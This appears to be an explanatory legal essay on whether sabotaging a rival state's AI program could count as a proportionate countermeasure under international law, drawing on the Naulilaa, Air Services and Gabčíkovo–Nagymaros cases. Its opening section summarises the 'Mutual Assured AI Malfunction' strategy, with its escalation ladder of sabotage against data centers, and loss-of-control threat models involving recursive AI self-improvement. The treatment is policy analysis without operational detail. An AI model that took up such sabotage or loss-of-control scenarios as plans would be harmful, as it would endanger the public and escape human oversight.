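# Proportionality of countermeasures when the injury is a possible future catastrophe

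## Countermeasures and proposals to sabotage a rival's AI program

In international law, a countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, short of force, that a state may take in response to another state's wrong against it. Its purpose is to make the wrongdoer comply with the law again, and it must be proportionate to the injury. States have defended countermeasures in disputes over air routes, rivers and taxes, where they could at least point to something the other side had already done.

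Since 2025 some writers on AI policy have described a harder case, in which one state fears that a rival's AI program will end in catastrophe because the rival will either use its AI to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. No harm has occurred yet, but the first state wants to disable the program and wants a legal basis for doing so. If it calls the sabotage a countermeasure, it has to name an injury that the sabotage can be compared with.

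### What a countermeasure is

Suppose State B seizes State A's cargo ship in breach of a treaty between them and refuses to return it. A holds deposits of B's central bank and must release them on request under a second treaty. A freezes the deposits until B returns the ship and pays for the delay. The freeze would ordinarily also be a breach, but as a countermeasure it is not wrongful. The commentary in the United Nations' *Article 22. Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act* adds that A's obligation to release the deposits remains in force during the freeze, and that A has a defence for not performing it only while the conditions for that defence are met.

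Countermeasures are distinct from retorsion, self-defence and necessity. Retorsion is unfriendly but lawful conduct, such as recalling an ambassador or ending voluntary aid, so it needs no legal excuse. A refusal to sell AI chips would usually be retorsion, unless a trade treaty forbids it. Self-defence can justify force in response to an armed attack. Necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation when nothing else would protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, even if the other state has done nothing wrong.

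The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of 34 experts, adopted the rules on countermeasures in 2001 as part of *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, usually known as the ILC Articles. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and most governments treat them as the best guide to customary law, the unwritten law that binds states through their general practice. Chatham House, a London policy institute, notes in a study of countermeasures in cyberspace that states argued during the drafting over several of the conditions for countermeasures. The United States thought it "far from clear" that most of these conditions were customary law, but made an exception for proportionality.

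Under the proportionality rule in Article 51, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered". The comparison also has to allow for how grave the wrong was and for "the rights in question". The ILC explains in its commentary on the countermeasures chapter that a state may suspend an obligation quite different from the one the wrongdoer broke, although proportionality will be easier to show if the two are closely related. Lawyers disagree about what else to weigh, in particular whether a state may consider what is needed to make the wrongdoer comply.

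The remaining conditions matter here because a sabotage plan could fail any of them before anyone weighed it:

- There must be a prior wrongful act by the state that the countermeasure targets. In 2008 a tribunal hearing a claim by Corn Products International against Mexico called this "an absolute precondition". Mexico said that it had imposed a tax in answer to American breaches. The tribunal had no jurisdiction to decide whether the United States had broken the law, so the defence failed for want of an established breach. On Chatham House's reading, a state also may not act in anticipation of a breach.
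- The aim must be to induce the wrongdoer to stop and make amends. Punishment is not a permitted aim.
- The measure must be temporary, and the state must choose one with reversible effects where it has an effective choice.
- The state must first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights before giving notice.
- The measure must not involve force.

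A state that takes countermeasures judges the facts at its own risk. In the ILC's view, an honest but mistaken belief that the other side committed a breach does not excuse the state, although Chatham House mentions suggestions that good faith might reduce its responsibility.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known account of sabotage between AI powers is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of Scale AI. They argue that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, without trying to stop it. In their view, each power will hold back from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI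 Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

The sabotage discussed in "Superintelligence Strategy" is meant to prevent two harms. The first is a "strategic monopoly", in which a state with far better AI than anyone else might find a way to track its rivals' nuclear submarines or shoot down their missiles, and could then dictate terms. The second is loss of control, which according to the paper would come through an "intelligence recursion", where AI systems take over AI research entirely and each generation designs the next. In the paper's example, an AI that does research at 100 times the human pace is copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. The paper argues that a state that ran such a process as fast as it could would very probably lose control of it.

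A rival AI program leads to either harm only if someone starts recursive self-improvement, it runs fast, and it ends in mastery or disaster before others can respond. A state that sabotages the program early acts before any of this has happened, whereas a state that freezes deposits over a lost ship is responding to an injury that has already occurred.

The measures form an escalation ladder that starts with espionage. The next steps are covert sabotage that degrades the training of a rival's models, open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that serve them, and physical strikes on the same targets. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and much of their advice is about keeping any clash small. They recommend that states explain the ladder to one another in advance,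 build large data centers away from cities, and accept inspections so that a rival can tell a dangerous project from a facility that only runs consumer services.

In an appendix, *Superintelligence Strategy* denies advocating attacks on other countries' facilities. It compares itself to Cold War analysis of mutual assured destruction, which described a balance of threats without recommending nuclear war. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the paper also advises states to expand their ability to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects, and such a deterrent works only if rivals believe that somebody would use it. A government that adopted the strategy would need to know whether it could lawfully carry out the threat.

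They do not address that question. Their chapter on deterrence makes no argument from international law, and their passages on legal frameworks concern the duties of AI agents, such as taking reasonable care and not lying. They argue on strategic grounds that states have the motive and means to sabotage one another's projects, and that it is therefore better to bring some order to the threat.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics that Hendrycks and Adam Khoja published in September, comes closer to a legal argument. The feared harms are the same two, and the measures again escalate from interventions that signal discomfort to severe sabotage, but the vocabulary is different. Hendrycks and Khoja write that others could consider the pursuit of AI dominance an act of war, and that critics who call the threat of sabotage coercive mistake self-defence for aggression. They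 argue that such a threat can be "a proportionate and justifiable response" to a bid for complete power.

They cite no legal rule for any of this. Proportionality requires comparing two things, and one of them here is a power the rival does not yet have. They also concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and predict that norms will shift as governments grasp the danger. That may be right, and customary law can change with practice, but a predicted change does not help a state that acts before it happens.

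Two of their clarifications make a countermeasures defence harder. They explain that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, so a state disrupts a project when it sees an imminent threat, whether or not anyone has attacked it. A countermeasure is always a response to a breach of international law. They add that the deterrent can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. Yet a government that does not know who is interfering with its program, or why, cannot know how to make them stop. Secrecy may not rule out the defence by itself, since some states and scholars want looser notice rules for cyber operations, and Chatham House thinks a countermeasure may sometimes stop a breach directly instead of pressing the wrongdoer to stop it. Even so, a state that wanted this defence would have to identify a breach and be ready to call off the sabotage once the breach ended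 and the rival had made amends.

### The dispute over whether it would work

The debate about MAIM has mostly been about stability, with little discussion of law. Hendrycks and Khoja summarize the main objections and respond to them. Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could provoke premature attacks. They also doubt that the threat would deter, since a state would lose its program whether it halted the program itself or had it sabotaged. David Abecassis suggests that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving too little time to react. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any country could pull decisively ahead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart.

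Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a country which automated its research first could turn a small lead into a huge one. They add that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would be problems in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This last point is a reasonable defence of the strategy, but it does not help a state justify a particular act of sabotage. If rivals have poor information about each other's programs, some will act on mistaken beliefs, and the law of countermeasures holds a state responsible for such mistakes.

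Barnett and Scher (2025) are more sceptical of the strategy in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of current AI development, they examine a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario similar to MAIM. They rate its risk of war as high and its risk of losing control of AI as medium, and they call its stability ambiguous. The level of security it needs is hard to get right, because it must keep AI systems away from terrorists while still letting rival governments watch and sabotage one another. They would prefer an international ability to halt dangerous development. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also favour restraint, which they consider the rational choice for both Washington and Beijing.

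### Why physical strikes fall outside the test

In September 2026 the press reported a blunter proposal from Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to the French technology site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, his report *Superpowers and AGI* urged the US government to plan for preventive cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centers. The aim was to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Stokes called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) described the report as a call to begin preparing. A Chinese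 news item, *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (看看新闻全球眼, 2026), dismissed the idea as wild talk from an anxious America.

Stokes was advising a government, not speaking for one. As of early December 2026, there is no well-known case of a government publicly threatening to sabotage a rival's AI program or defending such sabotage as lawful. This is weak evidence about what governments intend, because a state planning covert sabotage has reason to keep it secret. But it leaves lawyers with little to work from, because customary international law develops partly from the legal claims that states make publicly.

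Strikes of the kind Stokes discusses cannot be justified as countermeasures, even if they are proportionate. Under Article 50 of the ILC Articles, countermeasures may not affect the duty to refrain from the threat or use of force, however grave the injury or limited the strike. An arbitral tribunal applied this rule in *Guyana v. Suriname* (2007), after finding that military action by Suriname amounted to an unlawful threat of force. Suriname argued that it was responding to a wrong by Guyana, but the tribunal rejected the defence because countermeasures "may not involve the use of force". A state that wants to bomb a data center must therefore rely on self-defence or on authorization by the UN Security Council.

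The ban also covers threats, so it applies to some of what MAIM involves before any attack. A state could not defend a threat to bomb a data center as a countermeasure if the UN Charter prohibits that threat. Lawyers have not settled the old question of how far ordinary deterrence counts as a prohibited threat.

Cyber operations are harder to classify. Many states ask whether an operation's effects resemble those of a physical attack, so one that wrecked machinery or disabled a power plant might count as force. Hendrycks and colleagues liken covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment program. That comparison weakens a countermeasures defence, because Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges and many lawyers regard it as a use of force. States disagree about whether espionage breaches international law at all, and where it does not, a state needs no defence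 for it. That leaves Article 51's proportionality test to govern interference that slows or interrupts a rival AI program without the kind of destruction that would make it force.

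## How three tribunals weighed a response against a wrong

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury but provides no scale for comparing the two. Tribunals have seldom had to supply one. Lawyers studying how the comparison works in practice usually start with three decisions, about a shooting at a colonial fort, a change of aircraft in London and a dam on the Danube. In each, the tribunal had to decide whether one state's response was excessive compared with another state's earlier act.

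### Naulilaa: Portugal and Germany, 1928

In October 1914 Germany was at war and Portugal was still neutral. German South West Africa, now Namibia, needed food, and its governor, Theodor Seitz, sent an official, Schultze-Jena, to the border with Portuguese Angola to ask permission to bring supplies across. Schultze-Jena took about twenty men, including two officers and an interpreter, Jensen, who barely knew Portuguese. They camped beside the Cunene river, about 12 kilometres from the Portuguese fort of Naulilaa. The arbitrators later found that the camp was on Portuguese soil.

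The award, *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1928), reconstructs what happened next, though the arbitrators admitted that the account was uncertain because the four main participants were dead. A Portuguese lieutenant, Sereno, found the camp, and the two parties spent a friendly night side by side. Sereno wanted to take Schultze-Jena to his captain at Cuamato, some 50 kilometres from Naulilaa. Jensen mistranslated, and the Germans thought the captain was waiting for them at Naulilaa. On the morning of 19 October they rode to the fort with Sereno, who sent a man ahead to have a meal prepared.

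They found no captain there. Sereno produced his written orders, but Jensen mistook them for a letter that had just arrived. Schultze-Jena distrusted the letter and mounted his horse to leave. Sereno seized the bridle. According to every eyewitness except Jensen, Schultze-Jena then aimed his carbine at Sereno, and one of the officers drew a pistol. Sereno, who was unarmed, ordered his men to fire. Schultze-Jena and both officers died. The Portuguese interned Jensen and another German soldier who turned up soon afterwards looking for his commander.

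Seitz answered with force. German troops destroyed the Portuguese fort at Cuangar on 31 October and attacked four smaller posts between 4 and 15 November. A separate expedition captured Naulilaa on 18 December after a hard fight. The Portuguese retreated, much of the African population in the abandoned region rose against Portuguese rule, and Portugal had to send an army to retake it. After the war, Portugal claimed compensation under the Treaty of Versailles, and Germany replied that the attacks had been lawful reprisals. "Reprisal" is the older word for a countermeasure, and in 1914 it also covered armed force.

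Three Swiss arbitrators, Aloïs de Meuron, Robert Guex and Robert Fazy, rejected this defence in July 1928. Their first reason was that Portugal had done nothing unlawful. Portugal argued that the German mission was preparing an invasion, but the arbitrators doubted that anyone would give secret reconnaissance to a party that had heavy baggage, spoke no Portuguese and had to announce itself to every official it met. Germany argued that Sereno had set an ambush. The arbitrators replied that he had first told the Germans to go back across the border, and had later urged them to bring their bedding, which made no sense if he had invited them only to a fort an hour away. They attributed the deaths to the bad interpreter, to Schultze-Jena's imprudence in defying an officer who was carrying out orders, and to a gesture that Sereno could reasonably take as a threat to his life.

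Germany also complained that Portugal had interned the two survivors. The arbitrators replied that a neutral state may disarm and intern soldiers of a warring state who enter its territory under arms, and that Germany had never proved that the camp was on the German side of the border. Germany's other complaint was that Portugal had expelled a German vice-consul. This was at most an unfriendly act, and it came too late to justify the attacks. The vice-consul was still in office on 28 November, after German troops had destroyed all the posts except Naulilaa and long after Seitz had ordered the expedition there.

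The lack of a prior wrong was enough to defeat the German defence. The arbitrators added two grounds that would have defeated it even if Portugal had broken the law. First, Germany had not asked for redress before it used force. Germany relied on uncoded radio messages in which its stations told one another of the killings, but the arbitrators did not accept that letting Portugal overhear them amounted to a demand. Second, the attacks were disproportionate.

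The arbitrators took their definition of a reprisal from recent German scholarship, and it did not include proportionality. Most writers thought that a reprisal had to bear some proportion to the offence, but a few of the more modern ones disagreed. The arbitrators did not need to resolve this disagreement. They reasoned that even if the law did not require an approximate match, it must prohibit reprisals "hors de toute proportion" (out of all proportion) with the act that prompted them. They found an obvious disproportion between the incident at Naulilaa and the six acts of reprisal that followed.

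Zollmann (2016) writes in *Naulila 1914*, a history of the affair, that the arbitrators knew this ground was doctrinally the weakest of the three. Germany, the defendant, had given it some support by conceding in its pleadings that the harm done by a reprisal must be proportionate to the harm that prompted it.

The arbitrators made the comparison in one sentence, setting a single incident in which three men died against six assaults. They did not count the Portuguese dead or put a price on the forts before they found the attacks excessive. They left the amounts to a later stage, in which, as Zollmann recounts, Portugal claimed more than 27 million gold marks for direct damage and a further 2 billion for the violation of its sovereignty. A tribunal can evidently find a response excessive without measuring either side, if the gap is wide enough. This loose test can identify a response that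 hardly anyone would defend as proportionate, but it offers little help with one that is two or three times too large.

The arbitrators also mentioned, without relying on it, that Germany had a particular reason for restraint. In August 1914 the commander of a German post in East Africa heard a false rumour that Portugal had entered the war. Believing that the Portuguese at nearby Maziua were about to attack him, he struck first. His governor had ordered the border posts to avoid hostilities, but this post had no wireless and the telegram arrived too late. The commander's men killed the Portuguese sergeant in charge of Maziua and a local woman, and burned the Portuguese post.

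The attack on Maziua is the part of the case that most resembles a preventive strike on a rival. The governor of German East Africa expressed regret, and Germany accepted responsibility in principle instead of calling the attack a reprisal. The arbitrators required Germany to compensate the victims in full, even though the commander had sincerely believed he was in danger. Because Germany did not try to justify the attack, they did not have to decide whether a better-founded fear would have made a legal difference.

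The killings at Naulilaa happened twelve days before the first German attack, so the arbitrators at least had a completed event to weigh the response against. Under their definition, a reprisal could aim to prevent new offences as well as to obtain redress for the old one. But they measured the six attacks against what had already happened at the fort and did not ask how many future offences the attacks might have prevented.

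Lawyers still treat the award as the classic authority on reprisals, according to the notes in a teaching edition of the later *Air Services Agreement Case*. Under the ban on force, a state could no longer defend attacks like Seitz's as countermeasures, but the idea that a response can be plainly excessive carried over to measures that don't involve force.

### Air Services: United States and France, 1978

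The next dispute was much smaller. A 1946 aviation treaty and a later exchange of notes allowed American airlines to fly from the US West Coast to Paris via London. In February 1978 Pan Am told the French authorities that it would resume this route in May, with six flights a week in each direction. It planned to move passengers in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller Boeing 727, which airlines call a "change of gauge". Lori Fisler Damrosch, a deputy agent for the United States in the arbitration, explained in *Retaliation or Arbitration—or Both?* (1980) that the switch would have let Pan Am use its fleet most efficiently.

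The treaty had rules for changing aircraft in France or the United States but none for changing in a third country. France held that the treaty prohibited anything it did not permit, and refused to approve the plan. Pan Am flew anyway, and for two days the French police only wrote reports. On 3 May they surrounded the 727 at Orly airport and told the captain to return to London without unloading his passengers or freight. Pan Am then suspended the flights.

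The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day and started to prepare a response. On 9 May the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American air routes, ordered two French airlines to file their schedules. On 31 May it issued a second order that would have stopped Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles from 12 July, for as long as France barred Pan Am's service. The second order never took effect, because the two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July that required the Board to withdraw it.

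The award appears in the United Nations' Reports of International Arbitral Awards as *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978). France argued that the American measures were disproportionate because Air France's right to fly to Los Angeles was undisputed, whereas Pan Am's right to change aircraft in London was in dispute, and because Air France would have lost far more money than Pan Am had. The United States replied that the two services were roughly equivalent, and that withholding an undisputed right could be a proportionate response to the denial of a disputed one.

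The three arbitrators, Willem Riphagen, Thomas Ehrlich and Paul Reuter, approached this question on the assumption that France had broken the treaty. They began with a rule both governments accepted, that a countermeasure must have "some degree of equivalence with the alleged breach", and warned that this could be judged only approximately. In their view, a tribunal in a dispute between states had to consider "the importance of the questions of principle arising from the alleged breach" as well as compare Pan Am's losses with those the French airlines would have suffered.

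The arbitrators reasoned that the French position could affect far more than one route. The United States had built its air transport policy on a large number of agreements with other countries. If other governments adopted the French reading, American airlines might have to rearrange connections all over the world, and a few cancelled flights to Paris would understate what the United States stood to lose. The arbitrators noted that France and the United States had apparently never discussed the point in more than thirty years under the treaty. They wondered whether the dispute was a limited quarrel about a technical problem or the start of a reorganization of air transport in the region. They concluded that the response did not appear to be "clearly disproportionate" when compared with American policy as a whole.

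This reasoning makes sense, but it makes the test much harder to apply. Suppose that Pan Am had lost $1 million and that Air France would have lost $3 million (both figures are invented). If only losses counted, France would have a good argument that the response was excessive. But once a principle of uncertain importance also counts in the Americans' favor, nobody can say whether the response was proportionate, because the principle can't be measured in dollars. This gives a government that wants to respond strongly a good reason to describe its grievance as a matter of principle.

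The arbitrators acknowledged that neither government had given them enough evidence to affirm or reject proportionality in these terms, so they settled for "a very approximative appreciation". They also worked quickly, issuing the award eighteen days after the hearings ended on 21 November. They did not know whether the United States had been seeking economic reciprocity, trying to speed up a settlement or warning other countries, and they doubted that the responsible officials had studied the question very closely.

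Because there was so little evidence, the choice of standard probably decided the matter. The arbitrators asked whether the measures were clearly disproportionate, and when they could not tell, they resolved the doubt in favor of the United States. A tribunal that required the state taking countermeasures to prove they were proportionate might well have decided the other way on the same evidence.

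The similarity between the two measures also helped the United States. France had stopped one service under the treaty, and the United States was going to stop another under the same treaty until the first resumed. The tribunal said countermeasures aim to restore equality between the parties and encourage them to keep negotiating, and thought the American measures did this "in a negative way". A later study of a trade arbitration, *United States – Anti-Dumping Act of 1916*, cites the French-American case as an example of what the legal scholar Enzo Cannizzaro calls normative countermeasures, in which a state achieves equivalence by suspending the same obligation that the other side broke. A state that withholds what its opponent withheld can rely less on calculating losses. This would be little use to a state that sabotaged a rival's data center, unless the rival had sabotaged one of that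 state's data centers.

The tribunal ruled unanimously that the United States had the right to take its measures, although the arbitration agreement made this part of the award only advisory. On the main question, it held by two votes to one that Pan Am could change aircraft in London if the service remained continuous.

Reuter cast the vote against Pan Am on that main question. He joined the ruling on countermeasures but added a short statement of his doubts. He agreed that questions of principle belong in the comparison, but thought a tribunal should consider them "in the light of their probable effects" and judge proportionality by what the dispute was really about as well as by the facts the parties had presented. Since the tribunal had been unable to reach a definite assessment, he wrote, one could still have "serious doubts" about whether the American measures were proportionate.

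Reuter's remark is brief, but under his approach a state claiming that an important principle was at stake would have to meet a requirement missing from the main award. It would have to show what was likely to follow if the other side's position prevailed, such as which routes would close and which other governments would copy the French. No other tribunal member in the three cases came as close to considering probability when weighing a wrong. Reuter did not explain how likely an effect must be before it counts, or whether a very large effect could make up for a low likelihood. He was also discussing the effects of a position that France had already taken and enforced.

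The French act was complete before the United States responded. The police turned the aircraft back on 3 May, six days before the first American order and four weeks before the second. The harm to the French airlines was hypothetical because the order against Air France never took effect, so the tribunal had to consider what they would have lost. It saw no difficulty in principle with this, and the loss was fairly easy to estimate because an airline has a fair idea of what three weekly flights earn. So a tribunal may take future harm into account when the countermeasure would cause it. The tribunal did not say that a state could also treat a future harm as the wrong it is responding to.

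Two other passages are relevant to governments that act on suspicion. The tribunal wrote that a state may take countermeasures when a situation "in one State's view" results in a breach. Taken alone, this could suggest that a sincere belief is enough, a position the ILC later rejected. The 1978 tribunal did not have to settle the point because it had assumed a French breach. It warned more emphatically that countermeasures can provoke a further reaction and should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party".

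### Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros: Hungary and Slovakia, 1997

The third case involved far more money, and the injured state lost. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams, locks and power stations on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest, and to split the cost and the electricity equally. A dam at Dunakiliti in Hungary would send much of the river through a canal on the Czechoslovak side to a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo, before the water rejoined the old riverbed. A second dam, further downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary, would have a smaller power station.

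The project met intense criticism in Hungary. The government stopped work at Nagymaros in May 1989, extended the suspension to Dunakiliti in July and abandoned Nagymaros in October. This left Czechoslovakia with an almost finished power station and a canal with no water. It repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work and warned that it would otherwise build a substitute on its own territory.

Czechoslovakia began building the substitute, known as Variant C, in November 1991 at Čunovo, where it held both banks of the river, about 10 kilometres upstream of Dunakiliti. In October 1992 it closed the Danube with stone and concrete and sent 80 to 90 per cent of the water into the canal. The water returned to the main riverbed downstream, after bypassing a stretch that formed the border between the two countries and a low-lying plain on the Hungarian side, the Szigetköz. Slovakia took over the dispute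 when it became independent in 1993.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, decided the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* in September 1997. It first found that Hungary had broken the treaty, and rejected the plea of necessity partly because the environmental dangers Hungary feared were too uncertain. It then found that Variant C also broke the treaty, although the construction before October 1992 had been lawful preparation that Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned. Slovakia mainly argued that Variant C had been lawful all along. As a fallback, it argued that the diversion "could be presented as a justified countermeasure", which the Court addressed in paragraphs 82 to 87.

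The Court was satisfied that Variant C was a response to an earlier wrong by Hungary and that Czechoslovakia had first asked Hungary to comply. It then stated the proportionality requirement in nearly the same words that the ILC used in Article 51 four years later.

When it assessed proportionality, the Court quoted a 1929 decision about the River Oder, in which its predecessor had held that all states along a navigable river have an equal right to use the whole of it. The Court said that modern law had strengthened this principle for uses other than navigation, as a UN convention adopted a few months earlier showed. Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared resource by itself and deprived Hungary of its right to "an equitable and reasonable share" of the Danube, with continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz. The Court held that this was disproportionate. It gave no figures in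 this assessment, and it did not return to its earlier acknowledgement that Czechoslovakia had made "vast investments" and that leaving the system unused would have caused considerable financial losses and possibly serious environmental problems.

Slovakia had a serious answer, because Hungary had already agreed in 1977 to divert most of the river. The joint plan provided for a canal that could carry 4,000 cubic metres of water per second and guaranteed the old riverbed a minimum of only 50, or 200 if needed in the growing season. Variant C arguably divided the water much as both governments had wanted. The Court replied that Hungary had consented only to a jointly operated system whose benefits it would share. Hungary broke the law when it withdrew from that system, but it did not forfeit its basic right to a share of the river. The Court faulted Czechoslovakia for taking sole control of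 the water and using it essentially for its own benefit.

It is hard to tell how much weighing the Court did. It may have compared the injury in paragraph 72, which concerns the abandoned investments, with the loss of Hungary's share without writing the comparison down. Or it may have treated the right to share the river as decisive and the size of the Czechoslovak loss as irrelevant, in which case Czechoslovakia would have lost the case whether Hungary's breach had cost it $2 billion or $20 billion. The second reading fits the text better, because paragraph 85 does not mention the injury after stating the rule, but it fits the rule itself less well, because the rule requires a comparison with the injury.

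On either reading, the judgment weakens the case of a state that relies on the size of its own loss to justify a countermeasure. If the countermeasure takes away something that the law treats as a basic right of the other state, the first state's financial loss may not outweigh it. Because the Court found the diversion disproportionate, it did not need to decide whether Variant C was aimed at making Hungary comply or whether Czechoslovakia could have reversed it, and it left both questions open.

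The sequence of events was clear in this case too. Hungary broke the treaty in 1989, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river three years later, after long negotiations and several warnings.

### Vereshchetin's dissent

Judge Vladlen Vereshchetin thought the diversion was a lawful countermeasure (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vereshchetin*). He complained that the majority had rejected the response without indicating what else Czechoslovakia could have done. Ending the treaty would have given Hungary the result it wanted, and going to the Court first would have left the canal empty for years. More than four years passed between Hungary's first application to the Court and the start of the hearings.

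Vereshchetin accepted that proportionality was an uncertain test, and preferred the ILC's wording at the time, under which a countermeasure must not be "out of proportion" to the gravity of the wrong and its effects on the injured state. That wording is less strict than requiring equivalence. A tribunal applying it should weigh the rule Hungary broke and the concrete effects of that breach against the rules Czechoslovakia broke and the effects of those breaches. He conceded that this involved "a certain degree of subjectivity". To reduce it, he proposed that the Court should as far as possible "compare like with like", and he made three comparisons.

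The first was economic. According to Slovakia, Czechoslovakia had spent US$2.3 billion on the project by May 1989, not counting the electricity that would be lost or the cost of maintaining and eventually removing the structures. Hungary had given no figure for the actual damage that Variant C had caused it, but claimed compensation for possible future damage and for the risk of damage. Vereshchetin thought that uncertain long-term losses, "let alone the mere potential risk of such losses", could not be compared with the real and imminent threat of having to write off such an investment.

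The second comparison was environmental, and he thought it also favoured Czechoslovakia. Variant C had a smaller reservoir than the original project and excluded "peak mode" operation, in which the power station would have stored water each day and released it when demand for electricity was highest. If Czechoslovakia had abandoned the project altogether, the dry canal and other idle structures would have endangered the region's environment for a long time.

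The third comparison, which had decided the case for the majority, concerned the right to use the shared river. Vereshchetin saw losses on both sides. Czechoslovakia had completed 90 per cent of its share of the work when Hungary withdrew, and the system's design meant it could no longer use its part of the river for the agreed purposes. It responded by temporarily taking water that both were entitled to use. He argued that it could do this as long as Hungary stayed out of the project, at least up to the amount in the joint plan. Even if Czechoslovakia should have released more water into the old riverbed, he argued, this was only one aspect of proportionality and could not make the whole diversion unlawful.

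Vereshchetin's method has an advantage over the majority's because a government can see what goes into each comparison and argue about the numbers, whereas it has to guess from paragraph 85 why Czechoslovakia lost. But his method does not explain what a tribunal should do when the comparisons conflict. He never had to address this because, in his view, the first two comparisons favoured Czechoslovakia and the third did not clearly go against it. The majority evidently thought that a serious violation of Hungary's water rights was enough by itself to make the response disproportionate, and making three separate comparisons cannot settle that disagreement.

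Vereshchetin's treatment of time is also questionable. He wanted to compare only the effects between November 1991 and October 1992, the period named in the two states' question to the Court, but the Danube was diverted only at the very end of that period. Slow ecological damage would hardly appear in his comparison. Such damage is also difficult to price, which may help to explain why Hungary offered no figures. Vereshchetin also reasoned that a countermeasure is temporary, and that the target can limit its losses by returning to compliance. This is fair if the measure ends soon, but the Danube had been flowing through the canal for almost five years when the Court gave judgment.

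The phrase "mere potential risk" is easy to misapply to a feared catastrophe. Vereshchetin was discounting the potential losses of Hungary, the target of the countermeasure, so he was deciding how much uncertain harm to count against a state that takes countermeasures. He did not consider whether such a state may count an uncertain harm in its own favour. One can argue by analogy, though this goes beyond his opinion, that a tribunal should be equally sceptical of both. If a state wants to sabotage a rival's AI program, it would be odd to ignore the rival's possible losses while giving full weight to the saboteur's.

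Vereshchetin also counted a loss that was not quite final. Czechoslovakia had already spent the $2.3 billion, but he weighed the threat of having to write it off, which would have become certain only if the system stayed unused. The wrong itself, Hungary's withdrawal from the project, was complete, but he evidently thought a tribunal could consider consequences that had not fully materialized.

### The place of future harm

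Future harm thus entered the reasoning in several places. The 1978 tribunal considered what French airlines would have lost, Reuter wanted to know the probable effects of the French position, and Vereshchetin counted an investment that Czechoslovakia was about to lose. When deciding compensation in Naulilaa, the arbitrators held Germany liable for some of the damage from the uprising because it should have expected its attacks to cause unrest. Each of these harms followed from an act that a state had already committed, or would have followed from a countermeasure that a state had already ordered.

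All three tribunals compared the response with an act already done, and none weighed a feared catastrophe as the injury. The German commander at Maziua did attack because he expected an attack, but Germany did not defend him. Hungary feared for its environment and Budapest's drinking water, but it used that fear to explain why it had stopped its own work under the treaty, and it claimed necessity rather than a right to take countermeasures.

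No government in the three cases asked for a ruling that a possible future disaster counted as an injury, so the tribunals never ruled on that claim. A state that sabotaged an AI program because of what the program might one day do could fairly call the question open, but it would have no precedent from these cases to support its argument.

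## What Article 51 compares

The tribunals in these three cases applied different standards, and the ILC had to choose one when it finished its Articles in 2001. It adopted the International Court of Justice's word, "commensurate", and chose to compare the countermeasure mainly with the injury. The gravity of the wrong and "the rights in question" can also raise or lower the limit on the response.

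### The terms of the comparison

The International Law Commission (ILC) left "commensurate" undefined. Chatham House treats it as meaning roughly equivalent, and the word evidently allows some excess. *Article 51. Proportionality*, which contains the article and the ILC's official commentary, describes the American measures of 1978 as rather more severe in economic effect than the original French action, yet cites the award that upheld them as authority.

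The Articles define "injury" in Article 31, on reparation, where it "includes any damage, whether material or moral" caused by the wrongful act. The International Law Commission's drafting committee changed "consists of" to "includes" in 2001 because it wanted injury to be broader than damage. The new wording also covers what some lawyers call legal injury, the affront to a state when another breaks an obligation toward it without causing it any loss.

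A state can do little about a purely legal injury, which normally entitles it only to satisfaction, such as an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach. The committee considered a proposal to forbid countermeasures that sought only satisfaction, but rejected it because the proportionality rule already dealt with the problem. The committee thought it inconceivable that a state could properly take countermeasures against another that had stopped the wrongful act and paid compensation. Whether a state can enlarge a slight injury by adding harm it expects to suffer later is a separate question.

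The responsible state must also have caused the injury. In 2001 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled on American limits on cotton yarn from Pakistan. It held that an importing country could not blame one exporting country for all the damage to its industry unless that country's goods had caused all of it, and it cited Article 51 in support. By the same reasoning, if AI programs in several countries each added to a danger, a state that acted against one of those countries could not hold that country responsible for all of the danger.

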